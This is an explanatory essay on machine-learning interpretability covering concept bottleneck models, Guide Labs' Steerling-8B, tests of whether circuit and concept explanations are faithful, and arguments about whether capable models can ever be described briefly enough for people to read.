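In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models*, which base each decision on concepts named in advance. In a bird classifier, for example, one part of the model estimates concepts such as "orange legs" and "flat yellow bill" from a picture. A second part predicts the species from those estimates alone, usually using a weighted sum. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the species, and penalises errors in both.

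A person can see which concepts led to a prediction, correct a wrong one and check whether the prediction changes. But the network that turns pixels into concepts is an ordinary dense one, so the person can't see why it classified the legs as orange. The concept estimates are also usually graded values instead of yes or no, and a value of 0.7 can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem known as *concept leakage*.

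A weighted sum can't express every rule. Suppose an animal belongs to a class if it has white fur or brown fur, but not both. White fur alone must raise the score above the threshold, as must brown fur alone, and an animal with neither must score below it. An animal with both colours then always scores above the threshold, so the model wrongly accepts it.

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) puts a layer of learned gates between the concepts and the weighted sum. Each gate takes a pair of concepts and learns which of the sixteen two-input functions to apply, using the same smooth formulas as logic gate networks. The table shows accuracy on three image datasets, which cover 200 bird species, 50 kinds of animal and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

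| From concepts to class | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| Weighted sum of yes-or-no concepts | 63.6% | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Small dense network | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Gates, then weighted sum | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |

The gates beat even the small dense network, which is harder to read. They did not improve accuracy on a scene dataset with more than 500 classes, where both the gates and the plain weighted sum reached about 85%. Accuracy on birds fell to 63.3% when Vemuri and colleagues limited the gates to AND, OR, constants, and single concepts or their negations.

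On artificial images of spheres, cones and other shapes, the model exactly recovered the rules the researchers had chosen. Real photographs have no known rules to compare with. One gate for the grasshopper sparrow is on when the bird is mainly grey or has an olive belly, but not both. This rule is easy to read but may not be true of sparrows. Random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs, which suggests that many different sets of rules would do equally well.

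The gates are also less definite than their names suggest. For each image, a gate calculates all sixteen functions, multiplies each result by its learned weight and outputs the largest product. For example, a gate might have weights of 60% on AND, 30% on OR and 10% on XOR. If its two input concepts have values of 0.9 and 0.2, the products are 0.108, 0.276 and 0.074, so OR determines the output. If both values are 0.9, the products are 0.486, 0.297 and 0.018, so AND determines it. A reader who sees only "AND" therefore has the wrong rule for the first image. Even if each gate always used one function, the class would depend on a weighted sum of many gates.

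### A language model with labelled concepts

The AI company Guide Labs has built a much larger concept model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. In its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human concepts and to training data. It is a *diffusion* language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next one.

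General text contains far too many concepts for people to label by hand. Guide Labs' June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes an automated way to label them. The company cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model from Mistral wrote short tags for each passage. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger" and "Second-Person Address". A smaller model then labeled the 11 billion passages in the training text with these concepts.

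The company also had people check the labels. Reviewers saw words typical of a concept and rated possible labels for it from 1 to 5. Machine-generated labels averaged 3.98, labels written by other people 3.50, and labels of similar concepts 2.72. This test covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier step, with 100 concepts, people found a concept's typical words incoherent or noisy in 17% of responses.

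A label applies to a whole passage, not to a particular token, so training has to combine the model's estimates for all the tokens. If the model gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. Training compares this number with the label.

### How much of the output the labels explain

The concept layer comes after all the transformer layers. At that point the model has a list of numbers, h, for each token it has to fill in, and the concept layer splits it into three parts:

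h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + leftover.

The model learns the unlabelled concepts on its own. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside account of running the model, reports 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones. After the final stage of pretraining, the model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts per token.

The last step, from h to a score for each possible word, is linear, so the contribution of each part of h can be calculated separately. In an invented example, the word "stocks" scores 10, with 3 from labelled concepts, 5 from unlabelled ones and 2 from the leftover. Guide Labs correctly calls this split exact, but the leftover is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were nonsense. In ordinary use, the model's output is the same as it would be without the split. The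 split is informative only if the leftover is small and the labels are accurate.

During training, Guide Labs randomly removes parts of the leftover to encourage the model to rely on concepts. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% of the output by the company's measure, which adds up the absolute values of the contributions. In the "stocks" example, the figure would be 80%. It would still be 80% if the labelled concepts contributed nothing and the unlabelled ones contributed 8, so the measure doesn't show how much of the output a person could read.

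Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes a layer that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical report doesn't support that description, because three quarters of the concepts have no label and about an eighth of the output comes from a leftover component outside the concepts. Guide Labs tried removing this component but kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

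Even a complete set of labels would explain only the last step. The layer can show that "Risk and Danger" raised the score of a word, but not how the dense layers before it determined that risk was relevant. The report notes this limit and does not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head.

Users can also try to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its earlier layers. In a late version from the main training run, this failed for about a third of concepts at every strength the researchers tried. After they trained the model to respond to steering, its average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and its score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier version for the concept in a prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. Dense layers evidently don't learn to respond properly to a concept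 just because it has a labelled place at the end of the model.

### Benchmarks and outside assessments

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six small open models by their average score on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
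| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

The company says that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, which makes the result respectable. But Steerling-8B leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that test, it averages 52.9%, compared with 54.0% for Llama 2 and 54.6% for DeepSeek. All of these models are far weaker than current frontier models.

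The comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and design. Guide Labs trained much smaller models with and without the layer, and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with computation. It also found that its measures of interpretability improved with scale. However, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This limited the performance of the small concept models and made their improvement with size look steeper. The company did not report results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the layer.

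A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as little more than a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output. The post objects to training the model to match concept labels, because the model might learn to look interpretable without its concepts driving its decisions. The objection is partly mistaken about the last step, because removing a concept's contribution there changes the word scores by a known amount. It is fair about the earlier layers, which could reach a decision some other way and then activate concepts that fit it.

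## Whether the readable account is the true one

An explanation of a model is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produces the model's outputs. An explanation can be readable and match the model's output in every test, yet still be unfaithful. Suppose a mail filter applies the rule "(b1 OR b2) AND NOT b3", where b1 indicates a link, b2 an attachment and b3 a known sender, but every test message with an attachment also contains a link. The explanation "b1 AND NOT b3" is simple and agrees with the filter in every test, but it is unfaithful and will give the wrong answer when a message from an unknown sender has an attachment but no link.

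If an explanation makes claims about a model's parts, matching outputs are not enough. One program may multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up answers in a table. They give the same results, but damage to one part would affect them differently. Researchers therefore test claims about parts by changing those parts. The strictest common standard is *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which Gao and colleagues summarise as two conditions:

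1. If the explanation treats two values of a part as equivalent, swapping them must not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance.

For example, if a neuron's positive values all mean "double quote", then changing 0.8 to 2.5 should make no difference.

### Where the account is exact

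A rule list, a decision tree or a discretised gate network is its own explanation, because the text or diagram that a person reads is the program that runs. The same is true of most of a Transformer Program. However, the explanation is exact only for the finished model. The relaxed network used in training computes a different function, and so does a dense teacher whose outputs a logic network was trained to imitate.

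It also doesn't cover summaries. If someone looks at 500 gates and concludes that they detect wheels, that is a new explanation, and it may be false.

The full list of weights in a weight-sparse transformer is also exact, but it has millions of entries, so people read pruned circuits instead. These can mislead because they leave out most of the model. So can Python programs that replace attention heads, since they only approximate the heads, and concept layers, whose names may not match what their scores contain.

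### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

Drori's February 2026 replication of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers used four two-layer models. One was dense, and the other three had between 1 in 500 and 1 in 64 of their weights nonzero. The sparse models' circuits were usually smaller than the dense model's and looked interpretable, but they often worked differently from the models they came from.

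One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori then made up a nonsense version, where the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether the model learned the task, but 30 nodes is still very small for a task it presumably never learned.

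The circuit for the real pronoun task also misrepresented how the model finds the name. In the full model, an attention head at the end of the sentence attends strongly to the name. The circuit had no keys or queries, so its head attended equally to every token. It worked anyway, because the value nodes it kept were nearly inactive on everything except names.

Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the full one, so it can't have been the full model's question detector.

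Drori's last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for the first person named. The sentences used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two different rules would give the right pronoun.

| Sentence | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo went to the shop, Mia urged … | him | him |
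| Leo went to the shop, Alex urged … | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of mixed sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must have mostly followed the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they followed the second rule. Someone who pruned the model only once could easily have reached the wrong explanation.

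### How ablation can create an answer

Nodes in a full model often cancel each other out, and pruning can remove some nodes but keep the ones they offset. In this invented example, positive numbers favour "when" and negative numbers favour "is".

| | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| Node A | +2 | −2 |
| Node B | −2 | +2 |
| Full model | 0 | 0 |
| Node A alone | +2 | −2 |

Node A does respond to gender, but the full model shows no preference. Switching off node B creates a preference for "when", which solves the nonsense task. With 1,000 nodes there are 2^1,000 possible sets of nodes to keep, and the pruning program searches for one that gives the desired answer. Drori cites earlier work in which well-chosen deletions made even vision networks with random weights perform well.

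A commenter on Drori's post objected that a screw's shape can still be evidence of its purpose, even though anyone who searches enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find one that works as a screw. That seems right, but researchers then need a way to tell a designed screw from a piece of metal that works by chance.

Normalisation can also make a pruned circuit look better than it is. Transformers rescale each token's list of numbers to a roughly constant overall size before using it. Suppose the full model's list has 1 in the direction of the right answer and 10 in another direction. Rescaling the list to a length of 1 leaves about 0.1 in the answer's direction. If a pruned circuit has only 0.2 in each direction, rescaling raises the useful part to about 0.7, which is seven times the full model's value even though the circuit started with a fifth as much.

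Gao and colleagues admit that setting deleted nodes to their averages is a weaker test than causal scrubbing. They argue that pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This is plausible for random deletions, but a pruning program searches for the rare deletions that help. Performance collapsed when they removed a circuit from the full model, which shows that the circuit's nodes matter there, but not that they play the same role as in the pruned one.

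Drori set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful than OpenAI's. Drori later thought that setting the nodes to their average values might have been more faithful, although it led to circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's bracket circuit also correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model, which an accidental circuit would be unlikely to do. Drori draws conclusions only about the pruning method, and thinks the results provide little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea.

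### Proposed repairs

Another commenter, who had seen similar problems in related work, suggested *adversarial ablation*. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and a second program switches off some of the others to make the loss as high as possible. In the example above, it would leave node B on, and the nonsense circuit would fail. The second program has to switch off the same nodes for a whole batch of examples, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples. A simpler version switches off random subsets of the other nodes.

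Drori froze the normalisation so that the pruned model rescaled its numbers by the same factors as the full model. The circuits became much larger. They also handled same-gender sentences better in a model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in a model with 1,024. Luck may explain part of this, since all 100 runs for each model shared the same tuned settings.

Full causal scrubbing would be a stricter test, but nobody has found small circuits that pass it reliably. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that its second condition alone was much harder to meet than their own test. Their circuits met the first condition only on some tasks.

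A better test may still not single out one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right one of two names in a sentence, and penalised overlap with circuits already found. Two of the circuits were right every time with all other connections set to zero. Together they used 2,351 connections and shared only 96 (4.1%). Removing either one cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance.

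Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has many partly redundant ways of doing the task. Some of their circuits could also be artifacts of the search, because their method relied on setting connections to zero, much as Drori's did with nodes. In either case, a circuit that passes these tests may not be *the* mechanism for the task.

### Concept scores that contain extra information

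A concept bottleneck model can mislead even without pruning. Suppose two equally common bird species both have orange legs, and "orange legs" is the model's only concept. Guessing the species from the true concept alone gives 50% accuracy. But the model might give the first species a score of 0.9 and the second 0.7. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept predictions are perfect, yet a cut-off of 0.8 also separates the species perfectly. This is an example of concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above what the true concepts allow, which is 50 percentage points here.

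Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A person who sees a bird of the second species might change its score for orange legs from 0.7 to 1, because its legs are clearly orange. The model would then switch to the wrong species.

Leakage can occur even if the concept scores come from a network that never trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits, so the true answer was always "no". A second network used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%, because the scores still reflected the shapes of the digits.

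Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) used artificial images of shapes to compare two models that had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as its final layer could, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

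*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy depends on letting concepts take graded values. The table gives the range across three models of each kind.

| Images | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a model given the true concepts scores about 12%. The models with graded concepts scored 71–75% while predicting the concepts with 98–99% accuracy. Most of their success must therefore come from information outside the named concepts. On birds, where the concept list is much fuller, using yes-or-no concepts barely lowers accuracy.

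Yes-or-no concepts greatly reduce leakage, but they don't guarantee that a detector responds to the concept it is meant to detect. Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on synthetic pictures that gave a bird one attribute it doesn't normally have. Both kinds of model detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is below chance. The models may be recognising the species first and then filling in its usual attributes, in which case the concepts don't explain the decision because they are derived from it.

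*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate when a person corrects its concepts, and developers can train for that. This would solve the problem with the orange legs. The paper accepts that the concepts still wouldn't be a full explanation, but replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. Without leakage, though, a model's poor accuracy would at least show that its list was inadequate.

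### Simplified models on new data

Researchers often simplify a dense model before interpreting it, for instance by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and then simplified the keys and queries in the second attention layer.

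The simplified model, reduced to four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that the original needed for harder cases.

Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on its top-scoring token, the simplified model behaved like the original on new arrangements. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so someone studying the simplified model would have missed some of the original's failures.

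The problem also appeared in models that predict computer code one character at a time. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest differences arose when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. With one attention head simplified, the model matched 75% of the original's correct predictions on Java and as few as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear difference, so not every kind of new data exposes the problem.

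One reason is that an important feature may account for little of the variation in a model's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only two components of its activations were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance unless at least four were kept.

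A developer can avoid this mismatch by using the simplified model instead of the original, as happens with gate networks. The account then describes the system in use exactly, and any difference from the original changes what the system can do.

### What a test of faithfulness would have to include

Researchers often score a circuit with a formula like the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026):

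faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated).

If the full model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the fully ablated model 50% and the circuit 86%, the score is 36/40, or 0.9. The same calculation for the model *without* the circuit should give a score near 0.

These scores can hide cancellation. In the model with eight active neurons per layer, Korznikov and colleagues found that circuits of 20 neurons had an average faithfulness of 1.01. Their score can exceed 1 when the neurons outside a circuit push the model away from the right answer. Scores also depend on the ablation method. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a circuit for refusing requests that recovered 85% of the effect under one method but made the model more compliant under another. A score with a minimum of zero would have hidden this reversal. A good test would therefore use several methods, including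 adversarial ablation, and report scores without upper or lower limits.

It would also need a demanding comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random circuits of the same size, and every one ranks above all 100. But that is an easy standard for a circuit that a search program picked for its performance. A harder test would be to compare it with the best circuit the same program can find for a nonsense task, or in a network with random weights. Size comparisons also need to account for accuracy, since a circuit can be smaller just because it is less accurate. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) therefore compares circuits only when they match their full models equally well.

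Researchers would have to check that each part of a circuit behaves the same way in the full model, and swap values that the explanation treats as equivalent. For a concept layer, they would insert the true concepts and edit single attributes in the input. They could also scramble which concept is which, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. If accuracy doesn't then fall to chance, the model is using something other than the concepts' meanings.

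Finally, researchers would have to use the explanation to predict how the full model behaves on inputs unlike those they used to find the explanation, including inputs where the model should fail. They would need to write down the predictions before running the model. The simplified bracket models would have failed this test, though they would have passed one on familiar data.

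## Whether a capable model can be simple enough to read

Even a faithful account of a model may be too long for anyone to read. So far, people have fully read only models that are small or do narrow tasks. There is an argument that this will never change:

1. Capable behaviour depends on a vast number of facts and special cases.
2. An exact account of the behaviour must contain all of them.
3. People can follow only short accounts.

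If all three premises are true, nobody will ever read an exact account of a very capable model, whatever the model is made of.

### Facts and special cases

Capable models seem to contain an enormous number of features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites earlier research that found about twelve million readable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers behind that earlier work thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude larger.

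Many facts also can't be worked out from other facts. Knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help anyone guess the capital of Mongolia. If a model stores a million unrelated facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers, it needs about 10 million bits, because each choice among 1,000 options takes about 10 bits.

A long account can still be easy to read if each entry can be understood without the others, as in a dictionary. The table of next-token scores in OpenAI's sparse transformers has about 4.2 million entries, and each is clear on its own. A developer could also keep many facts in a database outside the model. Special cases are much harder to read when they interact, for example when sarcasm reverses the meaning of praise. Nobody knows how much of a capable model's knowledge interacts in this way.

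### Shannon's counting argument

The idea that an exact account must be long has some mathematical support. There are 2^(2^n) functions from n bits to one bit, or 256 for the three bits of the mail filter. Shannon proved in 1949 that some functions need large circuits, because there are too few small circuits to compute them all.

Most Boolean functions of n inputs need about 2^n/n gates, as Beame (2008) proves in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*. Each gate applies one of at most 16 operations to two sources, which can be other gates, inputs or constants. Combining these choices for S gates, and ignoring the order in which the gates are numbered, gives at most (64eS)^(S+1) different functions, where e is about 2.72. This is far below 2^(2^n), the total number of functions, until S gets close to 2^n/n. Lupanov proved in 1965 that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for any function,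 according to Beame and Sabharwal (2004).

Functions with much smaller circuits are extremely rare. A formula in *counting arguments, turing machines*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, implies that at most one in 10^77 functions of ten bits has a circuit of 25 gates or fewer.

However, the functions people want a model to learn are among the rare ones that need far fewer gates than most. A typical function of 784 black-or-white pixels has outputs as random as coin flips and would need about 10^233 gates, but a trained network with 48,000 gates recognises 97.69% of handwritten digits.

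Neural networks also tend towards simpler functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes a bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer, and proves that such functions have short formulas. If a function of 20 bits outputs 1 for only 50 of its roughly one million inputs, an OR of 50 ANDs can express it with 20 × 50 − 1 = 999 operations. A typical function of 20 bits needs about 52,000 gates.

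Shannon's argument therefore doesn't show that a capable model needs a long description, and nobody has come close to proving that a particular task needs one. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) reports that the best lower bound for any explicitly defined function of n inputs was barely above 3n gates, or about 2,350 gates for 784 inputs.

The premise is still plausible for unrelated facts, because no exact account can contain less information than the behaviour it describes. An approximate account can be shorter, but it may leave out rare cases, which may be the dangerous ones. A low average error is little reassurance. A layer that computes a million ANDs and always gets one of them wrong has an error rate of one in a million, but its output is never entirely right. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer can have an expected error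 rate below 10^−21 and still fail on most inputs.

### A transformer written as gates

Software could translate any transformer into logic gates if the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual method in proofs of this kind, which is to design a small circuit for each step of a layer and then join the circuits layer by layer. Each input length needs its own circuit.

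Most of the gates do multiplication. To multiply two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication, a circuit uses 64 AND gates to multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other. It then adds the resulting rows with 48 full adders of five gates each and 8 half adders of two gates each, for a total of 64 + 240 + 16 = 320 gates. Other designs use up to about 400.

For every token, a dense model with 8 billion weights multiplies nearly every weight by an activation. That takes about 2.6 trillion gates, not counting the ones that add up the products. The weights don't change after training, so software could simplify the multipliers. Even if it removed three quarters of the gates, more than 600 billion would be left. A person computing one gate per second would need about 80,000 years to process one token with the unsimplified circuit.

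This circuit is exact and discrete, and every gate has a known function, but nobody could read it. It is harder to read than the original transformer because each multiplication is spread over 320 gates. A reader who recognised the multipliers could group them again, but would still have 8 billion weights to interpret. Discreteness alone therefore doesn't make a model readable. It wouldn't make the model easy to verify either, since solvers have failed on some questions about networks of roughly 450 gates.

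### How neurons can share work

A dense model might still be a compressed version of something more readable. Elhage and colleagues suggested that it approximates a much larger sparse network. If so, it matters how much larger that network would have to be.

Storing features takes little space, but computing new ones from them takes more. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that has to compute the AND of every pair of its input features. The layer could use one neuron per pair, since max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 when a and b are both on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, that would take 499,500 neurons.

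The layer needs far fewer neurons if each one helps detect many pairs. In the design of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a random set of features, counts how many are on and subtracts one, with a minimum of zero. To find "A AND B", the next step averages all the neurons that read both A and B. Suppose there are ten of these. If only A and B are on, all ten output 1, so the average is 1. If A and C are on instead, only the neurons that also read C output 1. If just one of the ten does, the average is 0.1, which is close enough to zero. The method works only when few features are on at once, because otherwise most neurons would be active all the time.

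These small errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. Adler and Shavit designed a network that makes no errors, and proved a limit on how many features any network can compute in tasks of this kind. The table shows how the number of computed features grows with the number of neurons, n.

| Method | Features per layer | With 10,000 neurons |
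|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | n | 10,000 |
| Shared neurons, Hänni and colleagues | About n^1.5 | 1 million |
| Limit from Adler and Shavit | About n² / log n | 7.5 million |

The last two figures are only rough guides, because the formulas leave out constants and, for Hänni and colleagues, powers of logarithms, which can be huge. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that one of the formulas for computing all pairs includes the eighth power of a logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Taken literally, and with an allowed error of 0.1, that formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair.

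*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity in Adler and Shavit's work to rounding after each stage, but the two results also concern different tasks. Adler and Shavit's limit applies to a design that must be able to compute *any* list of ANDs, given suitable weights. A much smaller network may be enough for one particular list.

### What separate neurons would cost

Adler and Shavit's limit comes from a counting argument like Shannon's. Suppose a layer has a million input features and must compute a million ANDs, each of a different pair. There are about 500 billion possible pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify one and 39 million bits to specify the whole list. The network's weights must contain that much information, however the computation is divided among the neurons. If each weight stores one bit, a network with a single square weight matrix must be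 at least 6,200 neurons wide.

With a separate neuron for each AND, the layer needs a million neurons, about 160 times as many. However, each neuron reads only two inputs, and naming one input out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the full wiring list takes about 40 million bits, hardly more than the minimum. In this example, separate neurons make the layer much wider but don't make its description much longer. The main drawback is the extra computation. Written as an ordinary table, the wide layer has a trillion weights, nearly all of them zero, and wasted work on zeros is a large part of why weight-sparse transformers take so much compute to run.

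The features of real models may not separate so neatly, because they may be graded or overlap in meaning. Some sharing remained even in OpenAI's sparse models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little of it may be inherently useful, or that it might disappear in layers with millions of units instead of thousands.

Adler and Shavit also conclude that sparsifying or distilling a model beyond some limit loses some of its abilities. Shi, Li and colleagues caution that this applies to a real model only if its task meets the assumptions of the proof.

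It isn't clear how much trained networks share neurons in this way. Shi, Li and colleagues review experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to replace negative values with zero for 100 separate features. The first network seemed to do better than 50 neurons should allow, but later work traced its advantage to an unintended part of the task. Without that part, a network trained on squared errors handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When researchers instead used the fourth power of the errors, which penalises large errors more heavily, the features did share neurons, with five to seven neurons used for each feature and 10 to 12 features handled by each neuron.

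### How much a person can follow

People can understand very large designs if they can divide them into modules. An engineer who knows what a multiplier does can ignore its 320 gates. Modules also make circuits smaller. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* gives the example of a function that is the AND of two smaller ones. If each smaller function takes 20 bits, the whole circuit needs at most about 105,000 gates, whereas a typical function of 40 bits needs about 27 billion.

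Engineers choose to build modules, but ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having them. The learned circuit for the Game of Life was about thirteen times larger than necessary, and one learned sorting program contained no recognisable sorting method. Some models are simpler than they look, such as the small transformer whose translation shrank from 16 million lines to three, but most of what a language model does may have no such simple algorithm.

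People may also understand a short account and still not learn what they want to know. The five-gate checkerboard rule is easy to read, but its designers had to run it to find out how the pattern would spread. An AI agent that interacts with people and other software could be much harder to predict, even for someone who understood all its parts.

Researchers could instead read only the parts of a model that matter most for safety. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that a team at Google DeepMind has moved from seeking complete understanding to work it can test against specific safety goals. The opinion article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is more pessimistic and blames the field's lack of results on a flawed basic assumption.

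A reader can safely interpret one part of a model on its own only if they know that the rest can't interfere with it. Sparse connections help because a reader can trace everything that leads into a given unit, but the number of units to check grows quickly with depth. If every unit has four inputs, up to about a million units ten layers back can affect a single unit.

Other AI systems could read the model. If one gives people a summary, they have to trust that it left out only unimportant details. A formal proof would need less trust, because a simple program can check even a very long one, but someone still has to state exactly what to prove.

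### Whether the same patterns recur

Gao and colleagues admit that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That would be a problem for anyone trying to understand such models completely, not just for people who train sparse ones.

But Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers of all sizes, both sparse and dense, learn many of the same circuit patterns. If so, someone could learn a pattern from a small model and recognise it in a large one. The evidence is still thin. It is mainly that sparse and dense models make similar mistakes, which different mechanisms could also produce. Even if the patterns do recur, they would shorten only the description of a model's general methods, and unrelated facts and one-off exceptions would still have to be listed separately.

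## How interpreting dense transformers after training compares

Most interpretability researchers study existing dense models instead of training new ones to be readable. This *post-hoc* approach leaves a model's abilities unchanged and works on the largest models in use. But ordinary training does nothing to make a model easy to describe, so the resulting accounts are approximate, incomplete or both.

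### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Suppose a model keeps 4,000 numbers for each token. An SAE for it might have 100,000 features, each with a fixed direction, which is also a list of 4,000 numbers. For every token, the SAE sets most features to zero and tries to rebuild the model's list from the rest. Training minimises

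reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values.

Suppose each token's activation has only two numbers, the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The SAE can rebuild it exactly with 3 of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1), at a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of (0.6, 0.8) alone, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. If the model stores a concept in that direction, the SAE has found it even though the concept is spread across both numbers.

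Researchers then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights. One of these models was Claude 3 Sonnet, which had roughly twelve million readable features.

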